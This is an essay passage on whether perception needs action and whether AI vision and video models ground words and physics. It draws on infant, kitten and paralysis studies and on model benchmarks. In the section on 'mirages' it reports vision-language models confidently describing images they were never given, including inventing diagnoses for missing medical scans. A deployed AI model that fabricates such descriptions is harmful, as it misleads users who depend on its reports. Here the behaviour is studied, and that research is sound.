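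A 2023 follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, qualified the 2016 conclusion. People born without arms again recognized ordinary pantomimed hand actions as efficiently as other people. But they were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions when the experimenters reduced the actions to a few moving points of light. Having performed a kind of action therefore seems to help people recognize it when the view is poor, which supports the milder claim that acting improves perception. The study of facial expressions also raises the possibility that a person with lifelong paralysis may have developed an unusually efficient visual system to compensate.

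These studies are weaker evidence against Noë's view than against motor simulation theories. Noë holds that seeing a hand requires understanding how its appearance would change if you moved, and people without arms have been able to learn this all their lives by walking around other people's hands. Many also grasp things with their feet. Still, critics of AI cannot claim that recognizing what hands do requires having used a hand.

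### People who cannot move

Temporary paralysis is a more direct test of the claim that action is part of perception itself. Anesthesiologists use drugs that stop nerves from moving muscles without causing unconsciousness. In 1947 the anesthesiologist Scott Smith had colleagues give him one such drug, d-tubocurarine, at two and a half times the dose that stops breathing. They ventilated him, and afterwards he could report what had happened while he was paralyzed. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa cites complete paralysis in awake people as evidence against Noë. He argues that if perceiving consisted in exercising sensorimotor skills, people who cannot exercise any would perceive nothing, but they do perceive.

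Noë's reply about paralyzed people, that they keep their practical understanding, applies here too. According to Froese and Ortiz-Garin, the theory requires actual movement to acquire the skill, but only potential movement to use it. That answers Aizawa, but the theory then depends on its claim about how the skill is acquired, because a perceiver that already has the skill can apparently perceive without moving at all.

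Bermejo and colleagues defend a broader idea of activity. They mention people with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralyzed and can still learn to control a computer with their brain signals. They count shifting one's attention as activity, and they hold that there is always an active element in perception as long as a person is awake and can regulate things like attention and effort. On this view no waking person could be completely passive, so no experiment on people could count against the claim that activity is part of perception, and such experiments can't give the claim much support either.

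### Whether it matters who moves the camera

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on a blind person's back. Users learned to recognize objects when they controlled the camera themselves. According to Froese and Ortiz-Garin, this early research concluded that recorded signals are not enough for people to learn to perceive in this way. Later studies of such devices consistently found that people do better when what they feel depends on their own movements.

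This research has a confound, however. People who feel a recording while sitting still or making unrelated movements lose both control of the camera and any regular relation between movement and sensation, and either loss could explain their poorer performance. Froese and Ortiz-Garin therefore connected people in pairs, much as Held and Hein had connected kittens. They mounted two handheld devices on one sliding bar. Each device measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and vibrates with a strength that depends on that distance. The active person slid the bar past two objects, 5 and 8 cm wide, while the passive person rested a hand on the other device and let it move. Both then judged which object was wider.

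In 35 pairs, the active participants were right in 70.8% of trials and the passive participants in 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from an advantage of about 5 percentage points for the passive group to about 2 points for the active group, so any benefit of control in this task was probably small. However, several participants said they had counted how long each vibration lasted, which lets someone compare two widths without perceiving an object in space. The passive participants could also feel how their arms moved, whereas people watching a video usually have no such information about how the camera moved.

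Other experiments on adults do find that producing a movement oneself affects perception. When Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous moving patterns, they perceived different spatial arrangements depending on whether they moved their own heads or an experimenter moved their heads for them, even though the patterns reaching their eyes were the same. He concluded that the details of the motor command matter, not just its presence. When a display fits two arrangements equally well, the command provides extra evidence. Knowing one's own movements can therefore be useful, but these results don't show that it is necessary for perceiving a clear display.

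Controlling one's own movement is not always enough for perception to adapt, either. In a 1964 study, Held and Mikaelian gave people goggles that shifted their view. Those who walked around adapted, but those who pushed themselves in a wheelchair did not, even though they also chose where to go. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that this was because using a wheelchair was an unfamiliar skill. They predict that people would adapt eventually, and faster if they had used wheelchairs before.

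### Why these results carry over badly to networks

Every animal and person in these studies had a visual system that evolved in ancestors that hunted and fled, and had moved at least their eyes before the test. No study could test an animal with neither history, because even an animal that had never moved would have inherited a brain shaped by its ancestors' actions.

If an infant perceived whole objects on its first day of life, before it had done anything, that would be only limited evidence that perception doesn't require action, because enactivists could still say that the infant's ancestors had done the acting. A network that starts with random weights has no such inheritance, though its training data or its developers' design choices might make up for it.

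It is just as hard to apply the animals' failures to AI systems. The passive kittens spent a few dozen hours in the light, inside a striped cylinder, and Walk's results suggest that they ignored much of what they saw. A network may train on millions of hours of varied video, and the training procedure computes an error for every clip, whether or not it contains anything interesting. If the kittens failed because they weren't paying attention, there is no obvious reason to expect a network to fail the same way. If they failed because they had never learned how moving their legs changed their view, the network also lacks that knowledge, but it doesn't need it to guide legs.

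The experiments also test abilities, such as avoiding a drop or judging a width. Whether an animal's visual states refer to things in the world is a separate question. On the selection view, a passive kitten's visual states could be about edges even if it walked off one, because such states evolved to track edges.

A few researchers have tried the carousel experiment on machines. Bermejo and colleagues mention a 2005 version by Mototaka Suzuki, Dario Floreano and Di Paolo that used real mobile robots. Robots that developed their visual detectors while moving themselves ended up with different detectors and behaved differently from robots that developed them while something else controlled their movements. But the experimenters had first used simulated evolution to design the robots' control systems, so even these robots started with control systems shaped by earlier generations that acted.

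## Whether vision-language models use the images they are given

Pictures can ground a model's words only if the model uses the pictures. A vision-language model usually contains a language model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can often answer a question about a picture from the wording of the question alone. If it always did this, the reply that pictures ground its words would fail, whichever theory of reference is right.

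### Words from one child's camera

Some networks have only pictures to rely on. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained it contrastively, as in CLIP, but with video frames in place of web photographs and the speech around the child in place of captions. In the test, the network received a word and four frames, and had to pick the frame that showed what the word names. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 kinds of object and place, while a network that ignored the pictures would have scored 25%. CLIP scored only 66.7%, perhaps because categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous. A floor may well appear in frames that count as showing something else.

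Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the study with three children. They transcribed about 500 hours of video with speech-recognition software and trained separate networks for each child. On new frames from the same child's videos, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score came from a child whose parents often talked about things not in view. The networks also beat chance on the other children's videos, but they scored only about 28% to 37% on photographs of single objects against a white background. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on infants' video did very poorly on video from cameras worn by adults. So although the pictures clearly affect the networks' answers, a network's state for "ball" may respond largely to how balls look in one family's house.

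An enactivist can object that these networks learned from an active perceiver. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes how infants constantly move their bodies and so create much of what they see. When they hear an object's name, they tend to look at one object and leave the others in view unexplored. The boy had therefore largely picked out the balls and cups before the network received any frames.

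The objection is right about where the data came from, but the network received none of the boy's movement commands and no record of where he was looking. It also received no information about how his view changed as he moved, because each training step paired an utterance with a single frame, chosen at random from those around it. His activity could contribute only by producing better pictures, which a good photographer could also do. The study therefore counts against the enactivist claim that learners have to move themselves in order to develop, but only for the modest ability to match common nouns to pictures. It leaves open whether someone has to move to produce the data. A camera fixed to the kitchen wall might produce far worse training data, and training the same network on such footage would be a good way to test how much the boy's choices mattered.

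Software can do a little of the selecting. Parents' speech is only loosely timed to what the camera shows, so a frame may not contain the object they are naming. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a method that finds candidate objects, tracks them for a short time around each utterance and matches the utterance to the whole set. The method raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the 2024 network.

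Children also experience each day once, in order, whereas Vong and Lake's networks could go through shuffled data up to 100 times. Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusion about how children learn. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can learn to match words with objects in one pass through the video in its original order, which answers the objection about repetition and shuffling.

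### Links between words and pictures inside a network

A correct choice of frame doesn't show how a network connects the word to the picture. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced the connection in small networks trained from random weights. They first used transcripts of adults talking to children, which include notes about the scene. Each noun had two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network started with no information linking "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

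They then measured how much a matching note helped the network predict the spoken word. For a word w, the gain is the average of

log P(w | note mentions w) − log P(w | note mentions something else)

Early in training, words whose two codes often appeared close together in the training text had larger gains. This relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, so simple co-occurrence doesn't explain all of the gain.

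Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the input to another. Wu and colleagues suspected that the network relied on the heads that carried information from the noun in the note to the place where it predicts the next word, so they switched those heads off. The average surprisal of the correct word (the negative logarithm of its probability) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. With natural logarithms, the difference of 0.86 between the two results means that the correct word was about 2.4 times less probable when the suspected heads were off.

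In this experiment both codes stood for words, so the network had learned to connect one symbol with another. A second experiment replaced the notes with photographs, which an image network trained without text had turned into vectors. Wu and colleagues found heads that drew at least 90% of their information about the image from the patches showing the object being discussed. Switching these heads off raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, compared with 7.87 for randomly chosen heads. The effect is smaller than with the notes, but it comes from an intervention inside the network, so it is good evidence that the part of the picture showing a book helps produce the word "book".

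Wu and colleagues relate their result to Harnad's demand for a causal link between symbols and things. They traced the part of that link from the picture to the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this part sensorimotor grounding and would still ask what makes the picture's vectors about books. The networks were also small, and although Wu and colleagues found attention heads that behave similarly in LLaVA-1.5, a full-size vision-language model, they did not switch them off there.

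### What a model knows when there is no picture

If training on pictures teaches a model about physical things, some of that knowledge might show up in answers to ordinary text questions. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared Meta's text-only Llama models with the vision models that Meta built from them, without giving either any images. The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly and its text-only counterpart 68.0%. For the larger pair, the figures were 85.5% and 78.8%. The gap was widest on questions with the most concrete words, by people's ratings. ("Apple" is concrete and "justice" is not.)

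This result seems to conflict with how Meta trained the models. Meta said when it released the vision models that it had kept the language model's weights fixed while training the parts that process images, so that performance on text would not change. If so, the two models in a pair should answer text questions in nearly the same way, and the gap probably comes from something else, such as a difference in later fine-tuning. Roy and colleagues also caution that they tested only one family of models and could not separate the concreteness of words from how common they are.

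In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from vision. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. Across four pairs of models, the model with vision scored on average only 2.3 percentage points higher than the one without. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. The models did worse on questions about sight than on questions about the other senses, mainly because they struggled with shapes and positions. Newer, stronger models would presumably score higher, but the comparison within pairs depends less on how strong the models are.

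Captions may explain part of this. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, used a test from psychology. "He hammered the nail into the wall" implies a horizontal nail without mentioning its direction, so a model that captures the implication should rate the sentence as more similar to a picture of a horizontal nail than to one of a vertical nail. ImageBind, the model they mainly tested, was sensitive to implied color and shape, but not to implied orientation or to how large an object would look or how loud a sound would be from the viewer's position.

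An enactivist might point out that apparent size and loudness both depend on the perceiver's distance, and that people learn this kind of thing by moving around. But people also seldom mention either in a caption, so contrastive training does little to teach them to a model. Training on captions that mention distance would help decide between these explanations.

### Answers about images that are not there

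The main evidence that large models neglect their images comes from tests that leave the images out. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and gave them to leading models of late 2025 with no picture attached. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" A good answer would point out that there is no X-ray. Every model tested described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, averaged over 20 subject areas. When the prompt included extra instructions of the kind developers commonly use in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

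Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model was never given. Mirages can do harm in medicine, where an upload may fail without anyone noticing. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it tended to report disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

They also gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, because most of the questions are multiple choice. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or 45%, of its accuracy above that level, which is still a lot for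 questions that are supposed to require an image.

Mirages have at least three possible explanations, with different implications for grounding. The first is that the wording of the benchmark questions reveals the answers. This is clearly true of one benchmark. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a large collection about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading vision-language model and scored over 10% better than radiologists on average. Since it never saw the X-rays, it must have learned patterns in how people or programs had written the questions.

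A leaky benchmark can't explain why models describe X-rays that don't exist, because in that test there was no score to inflate. The second explanation, that language dominates, fits better. A model that has learned what usually follows a question about an X-ray can continue in the same way whether or not there is an X-ray. Yet language does not dominate everywhere, and the best evidence for this comes from *Mirage* itself. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, and then tested the models, with images, on the quarter or so that remained. GPT-5.1 scored as follows:

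| | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| All questions, no images | 47.9% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| All questions, with images | 76.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Remaining questions, with images | 67.1% | 41.1% | 15.4% |

GPT-5.1 had answered all the remaining questions incorrectly without the images. When given the images, it answered two-thirds of those from MMMU-Pro correctly, so it almost certainly used them. The images seem to have helped very little on the microscope questions. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images, and their results suggest that use varies greatly between subjects.

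The third explanation is that the models' visual states refer to nothing, but mirages are weak evidence for that. People with Anton syndrome, who have lost their sight through brain damage and don't realize it, may confidently describe a room they cannot see. They are wrong about the room, but their words still refer to windows and chairs. A critic can fairly reply that these people once saw windows and the model never has, so the comparison shows only that inventing what one sees is compatible with reference.

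Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages inside two open models and suggest that there are two kinds. In one, the model answers from the wording without using visual information. In the other, it forms internal states like those a real picture would have produced. An answer counted as mirage-like if it was nearly the same with the image as without it, and they trained simple classifiers to predict this from a model's internal values while it had the image. On radiology questions, the classifiers were right 75% and 72% of the time for the two models, compared with about 62% and 59% for classifiers that used only the words of the answers. Classifiers that compared the internal values with and without the image were right at least 96% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the labels also depended on how much the image changed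 the answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis. The second kind, if it exists, resembles the illusory edges people see in Kanizsa's triangle. On the selection view, a state can misrepresent a fracture only if it has the function of representing fractures, so a mirage of this kind would require reference and could not be evidence against reference.

### Why training permits it, and a remedy

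Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the loss that developers use in training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference between their losses is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount that the image tells you about the answer once you know the question.

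Suppose a certain kind of yes-or-no question always has a clear answer in the picture, and "yes" is right half the time. A model that ignores the picture then has an average loss log 2, or 0.69, higher than one that uses it. The difference falls to 0.33 if "yes" is right 90% of the time, and to 0.06 at 99%. At 99%, training would barely favor a model that examines the picture over one that always gives "yes" a 99% probability. Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched pictures, so training doesn't penalize mirages.

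The formula matters for the selection view because I(A; V | Q) is the most that information from the picture can help in this kind of training. When the wording of the question almost determines the answer, training hardly selects for visual states. Across the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. A single model could therefore have well-selected visual states for some subjects and almost none for others, so asking whether the model as a whole is grounded in its images would be too coarse.

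Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy called TIDE. The first stage trains the small network that connects images to the language model by contrasting the right image for a question with wrong ones. In the second stage, each question appears four times: with its own image, with a black one, with a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, say) and with one of a different kind. For the last three, the target answer is that the model can't answer from this image. They applied TIDE to ten open models, some more than once. The models answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases before this training and in 3% to 18% afterwards.

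A separate experiment varied the examples used to fine-tune one model. Fine-tuning on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about the correct image left the rate at 77%. Only examples with a blank or wrong image brought it down to 6%, so the improvement doesn't come from a general reluctance to answer.

The method also made the models decline more questions that they could have answered. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, such refusals rose from 3% to 15% of questions with the right image. In one run with another model, they reached 44%, and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also still produced mirages for 24% of wrong images of the same kind as the right one, compared with fewer than 1% of blank images. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and the leading commercial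 models may respond differently.

TIDE is still passive training, since its developers prepared all the images in advance. With better-chosen data, a model can evidently learn to check whether an image is relevant to a question, even without a body or any exploration.

### Tasks that need a second look

Active vision is the thesis that seeing depends on directing one's gaze, checking a guess and looking again. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ActiveVision to test whether vision-language models do anything similar. In one task, the model has to follow a tangled rope from one end and list the labeled points along it in order. Others ask it to count the separate fields in an aerial image or find the differences between two panels of shapes. A program first draws each figure with random curves and positions, so the right answer is known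 exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture. Zhang and colleagues designed the figures so that no short description would preserve what the answer depends on, which means a model that summarizes the picture once and reasons from the summary should fail.

The test has 17 tasks with five pictures each. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. None of the six models got any picture right on the rope task. A count that is off by one earns nothing, but the models made larger errors than that. They lost the path within the first step or two, and they left out a larger share of the things to be counted when there were more of them. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% with no reasoning to 10.6% with the most, at nearly a hundred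 times the cost. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% without the images, so on these tasks the pictures did not measurably improve its score until it reasoned about them. These models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents, models that can write and run programs to do things like crop a picture or trace an outline. The agents scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. They did best on tasks where a program could do the measuring, such as comparing shapes, and all of them failed at counting tangled loops. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor. The agent drew the resulting path over the picture and accepted it, although a person would have seen the mistake at a glance.

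Zhang and colleagues connect their benchmark with O'Regan and Noë's account of vision. They take this tradition to predict that a system unable to redirect its sensors will fail at problems people solve routinely. The models did fail, but this is weaker support for enactivism than it appears. People have to move their eyes along a rope because they see sharply only in a small central region. A vision-language model receives every patch of the picture at once, and what Zhang and colleagues call active observation would mean shifting its attention among those patches as it reasons. This brings in no new visual input, and nothing changes the way a plate's outline does when you raise your head. A model could become very good at this without learning how views change with movement.

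The benchmark also records only answers, so the models may have processed the picture repeatedly after the detail they needed had already been lost. Training on captions does little to make the image network preserve the exact course of a rope. If that is the cause, looking again would not help. The agents' results fit this possibility to some extent. The agents could crop and enlarge the picture as often as they liked, and used image tools about 20 times per item, yet even the best of them failed on half the items. An enactivist can reply that the agents had the means to look again but lacked the skill, which comes from practice. That is plausible, but it is the claim about development, and someone could test it by training a model on recordings of people tracing ropes and seeing whether it learns to trace new ones.

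We could infer little about reference even from a complete failure at tracing. A person who saw the tangled rope for a fifth of a second couldn't list the points along it either, but would still have seen a rope.

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, draw the critics' conclusion from another failure. They showed a model a slightly turned human figure made only of dots, and it described a constellation. People recognize such figures easily, and Kadambi and colleagues think this ability comes from long experience of one's own body. The study of people born without arms, who were less accurate with arm movements shown as dots, gives that idea some support. But Kadambi and colleagues also expect better training to remove many such failures. They report that Gemini 2.0 missed these figures even when the limbs were exaggerated. Gemini 2.5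 Pro, which also has no body, did markedly better, though it still sometimes failed when the figure was turned.

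## What models learn about physical objects from watching video

A vision-language model can answer many questions about a picture using what it learned from text, so it is hard to tell what it learned from pictures. Models such as V-JEPA learn from video without text, so what they know about physical objects must come from the video or from their design. The selection view gives a reason to look for states in these models that track hidden objects, such as a cup behind a box. To do this, AI researchers have borrowed a test that developmental psychologists used to look for something similar in infants.

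### A ball behind a screen

In the violation-of-expectation method, an experimenter shows an infant two scenes that are alike except that something impossible happens in one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops, the ball is gone. If infants look longer at this scene than at one where the ball is still there, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing.

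With a network, researchers measure prediction error and call it surprise. The network receives the first part of a clip and predicts vectors for the rest, and surprise is the average size of the difference between the predicted and actual vectors. Take the patch of the picture where the ball should be, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that each vector has two numbers. The ball's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and the bare floor's is (0.1, 0.3). A network that keeps track of the ball might predict (0.7, 0.2). If the ball is there, its error is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and if the floor is bare, it is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. A network that loses track of the ball might predict (0.2, 0.3), which is close to bare floor:

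| | Ball there when the screen drops | Bare floor when the screen drops |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolled behind, network tracks it | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Ball rolled behind, network loses it | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| No ball rolled behind | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The last row tests for a shortcut, which is to always predict bare floor. A network that does this has a higher error for the ball that appears from nowhere, which is the right result, but also for the ball that was there all along. It gets one pair of clips right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%. This is why the main benchmarks use sets of four clips, in which the ending that is impossible in one pair is possible in the other.

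### Simple scenes and realistic ones

Video models are now very good at telling physically possible clips from impossible ones when the scenes are simple, but poor at it when the scenes are realistic. In 2025, V-JEPA reached 98% accuracy on the older IntPhys benchmark, which has basic scenes with little variety. On IntPhys 2, the main realistic benchmark, people score 96% and guessing would score 50%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using the internal vectors of video models scored roughly 55% to 68% on it, depending on the model and the kind of violation.

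*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) measured V-JEPA's surprise at pairs of clips, one physically possible and one impossible, without training it for the task. Its surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, a network that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. So did two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to state in words which clip was impossible.

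A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons, was right more than 70% of the time on every property in that comparison. It went through those hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing. A version trained only on short clips of people doing things like throwing or uncovering objects scored close to chance.

V-JEPA's scores on separate properties are good evidence that it has states that track lasting objects, but little evidence that it has states that represent them as solid. Garrido and colleagues compared five trained networks, smaller than the one that scored 98%, with twenty untrained ones. On IntPhys, the trained networks averaged 86% for object permanence, the principle that things still exist when out of sight, and the untrained ones averaged 51%. For shape constancy, the averages were 84% and 52%. But on GRASP, the trained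 networks were not reliably better than untrained ones at detecting solid objects that pass through each other or collisions with impossible outcomes.

The success with permanence also bears on the pixel problem, the worry that a state refers to a pattern on the sensor and not to the thing that produced it. While the screen hides the ball, the frame contains no ball-like pattern, yet V-JEPA's prediction still depends on the ball. A skeptic can reply that the prediction depends on the ball-like pattern from a second earlier, since V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at once. But that earlier pattern helps predict what the falling screen will reveal only because balls continue to exist behind screens. On the selection view, the ball therefore explains better than the pattern does why training kept the states that produce the prediction.

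*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original IntPhys, partly because models must keep track of objects for longer. It uses 1,416 clips of about ten seconds, made in a game engine, with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many clips, a moving camera that turns away from an object and back. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98% on the original benchmark to 54% on the main part of IntPhys 2. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. Those are each model's best results across several settings. Newer language models may do better.

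The V-JEPA models did no better with a fixed camera, so camera movement doesn't explain the drop. Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is part of the explanation. Some of these models process 16 frames at a time. If those frames are close together, they may not include the moment when the ball went behind the screen, and if they are spread over ten seconds, the motion between them is jerky. A person who could remember only the last three seconds would also fail many of these tests, even if they understood that objects continue to exist when hidden. So we can't tell from the low scores how much V-JEPA 2 fails because it hasn't learned about objects and how much because it can't remember enough of the video.

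The new results also weaken the contrast that Garrido and colleagues drew between predicting vectors and predicting pixels. Bordes and colleagues found that Cosmos, a model designed to generate video, scored 85% on the original IntPhys, close to V-JEPA 2's 87%. On IntPhys 2, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that generators perform about as well as networks that learn only to represent video.

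### What surprise measures

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, question whether high prediction error means a network has detected something impossible. They rendered clips of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In some clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. A network that represents the platform as solid should have a higher error on the impossible clips, where the ball stops over the gap or falls through the platform, than on the possible ones.

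V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the platform. With one fixed threshold for calling a clip impossible, it was right 81% of the time over the gap and 27% of the time on the platform, where it flagged every normal landing as impossible. Perhaps V-JEPA 2 predicts that a falling ball will keep falling regardless of what is underneath. That would fit the weak results on solidity in the earlier study.

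In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues replaced clips with a single frame repeated throughout. The error rose on average, even though nothing happens in such a clip. They also found that changing colors raised the error of three models that predict the results of actions, including LeWorldModel, whose developers had reported in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that its surprise rose when objects suddenly jumped to another place. The 98% on IntPhys still stands, because the matched clips there control for much of what makes a scene hard to predict. But these results mean that surprise is useful mainly for comparing well-matched clips.

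Even then, the difference may come from the wrong part of the picture. A frame often has 196 patches, so the worked example's difference of 0.20 in one patch changes the frame's average by only 0.001, and small differences elsewhere can outweigh that. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation became visible and measured surprise only there. For a V-JEPA model early in its training on infants' head-camera video, this local measure disagreed with the overall measure on 43 of 150 pairs of clips. On clips that test whether objects move along continuous paths, a larger model trained on two million internet videos scored 68% overall and 73% on the local measure, so its overall score holds up. A model similar to the first, trained on video from three young children, scored about 80% overall but only 54% on the local measure, so its overall score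 is poor evidence that it represents continuous motion.

Models trained on infants' footage generally perform poorly. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) introduced a model trained on video from three children, and Xu and Cai report that it did poorly on IntPhys 2. An enactivist could argue that the model lacked the infants' own activity, since it received nearly the same views as the children and learned much less. But it also received far less video than the larger models, which did better on several tests without acting either.

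### Generated video and filmed experiments

Researchers can test a video generator by comparing its output with film of what really happened. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, each twice and from three angles. In one, a row of dominoes topples toward a rubber duck in the middle of the row. The generator receives three seconds of film, or only the last frame of that clip, and produces the next five seconds. Its Physics-IQ score depends mostly on whether things move in the right places at the right times. Two real takes of an experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100 means that the generated video matches the real film as closely as the two takes match each other.

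*K2V* (2026) reported a score of 55.0 in November 2026 on Physics-IQ Verified, the current version of the Physics-IQ benchmark. Its system uses a separate planner to work out the scene at chosen moments, and a video model only fills in the motion between them. The strongest image-to-video models recently added to the leaderboard were FLUX 3 at 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro at 50.0. The best of the eight models that Motamed and colleagues tested in the original study scored 29.5.

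Some of that rise comes from changes to the test. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-IQ Verified* that a third of the written descriptions of the experiments were wrong or unclear, and that many of the films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring formula, and most models' scores went up. Scores on the original test have also risen, but by less. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) reports a score of 38.3 for the open model Wan 2.2, and 44.9 when the model also receives guidance about the sequence of events.

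Motamed and colleagues found no significant relationship between how real a generated video looked and how closely it matched the real footage. Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones, but Sora had the lowest score, 10.0, partly because it kept cutting to other shots. When the footage showed someone lowering a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 continued it with a candle that appeared from nowhere and caught fire from the match. Each frame looked fine on its own, but a generator that makes candles appear this way has not reliably learned that objects persist. A low score is harder to interpret, because it can also result from a moving camera or from a plausible continuation that differs from the footage.

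### Boxes near the edge of a table

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, avoid this difficulty by testing only the outcome. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box sits slightly less than halfway over the edge of a table in one picture and slightly more than halfway in the other, so it stays in the first and falls in the second. A video model generates what happens next from each picture and passes a pair only if it gets both outcomes right. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, while a model that generates the same outcome for both pictures would pass none.

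The best of eleven current video models, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of the pairs. No model passed more than 5.3% of the simulated half. These figures are slightly low because videos with unclear outcomes counted as wrong. Luo and colleagues then placed the objects at four equally spaced positions, so that only the second of the three moves between positions crossed the tipping point. The outcome in the models' videos changed about as often on the other two moves as on the one that crossed it.

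When the prompt stated what would happen, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 passed 73.7% of pairs. It could usually draw the box falling or staying put, but it could not work out from the picture which would happen. This is a serious weakness in a model meant to simulate the world. It has less bearing on whether the model represents boxes, since a person can see a box and still misjudge whether it will fall.

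Lack of action alone also can't explain the failure. Luo and colleagues gave the same pictures to Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that has no body either. It changed its answer on 61% of the moves that crossed the tipping point and on only 15% of the others. Text in its training data may have helped, because people have often written that an object falls when its center of gravity is past the edge. But the model also had to locate the box in the picture, which it evidently could do.

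### Laws and nearest cases

A video model could predict well by learning how things behave, or by finding the most similar clip in its training data and continuing the same way. The best recent evidence that generators can learn how things behave comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which further trained six existing generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes as in an earthquake. The training corrected only errors in predicting the video. Each generator also received the ceiling's movement as an input, but not the lamp's.

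A hanging lamp is a pendulum, and the time T that a pendulum takes to swing back and forth grows slightly with the size of the swing:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ²/16)

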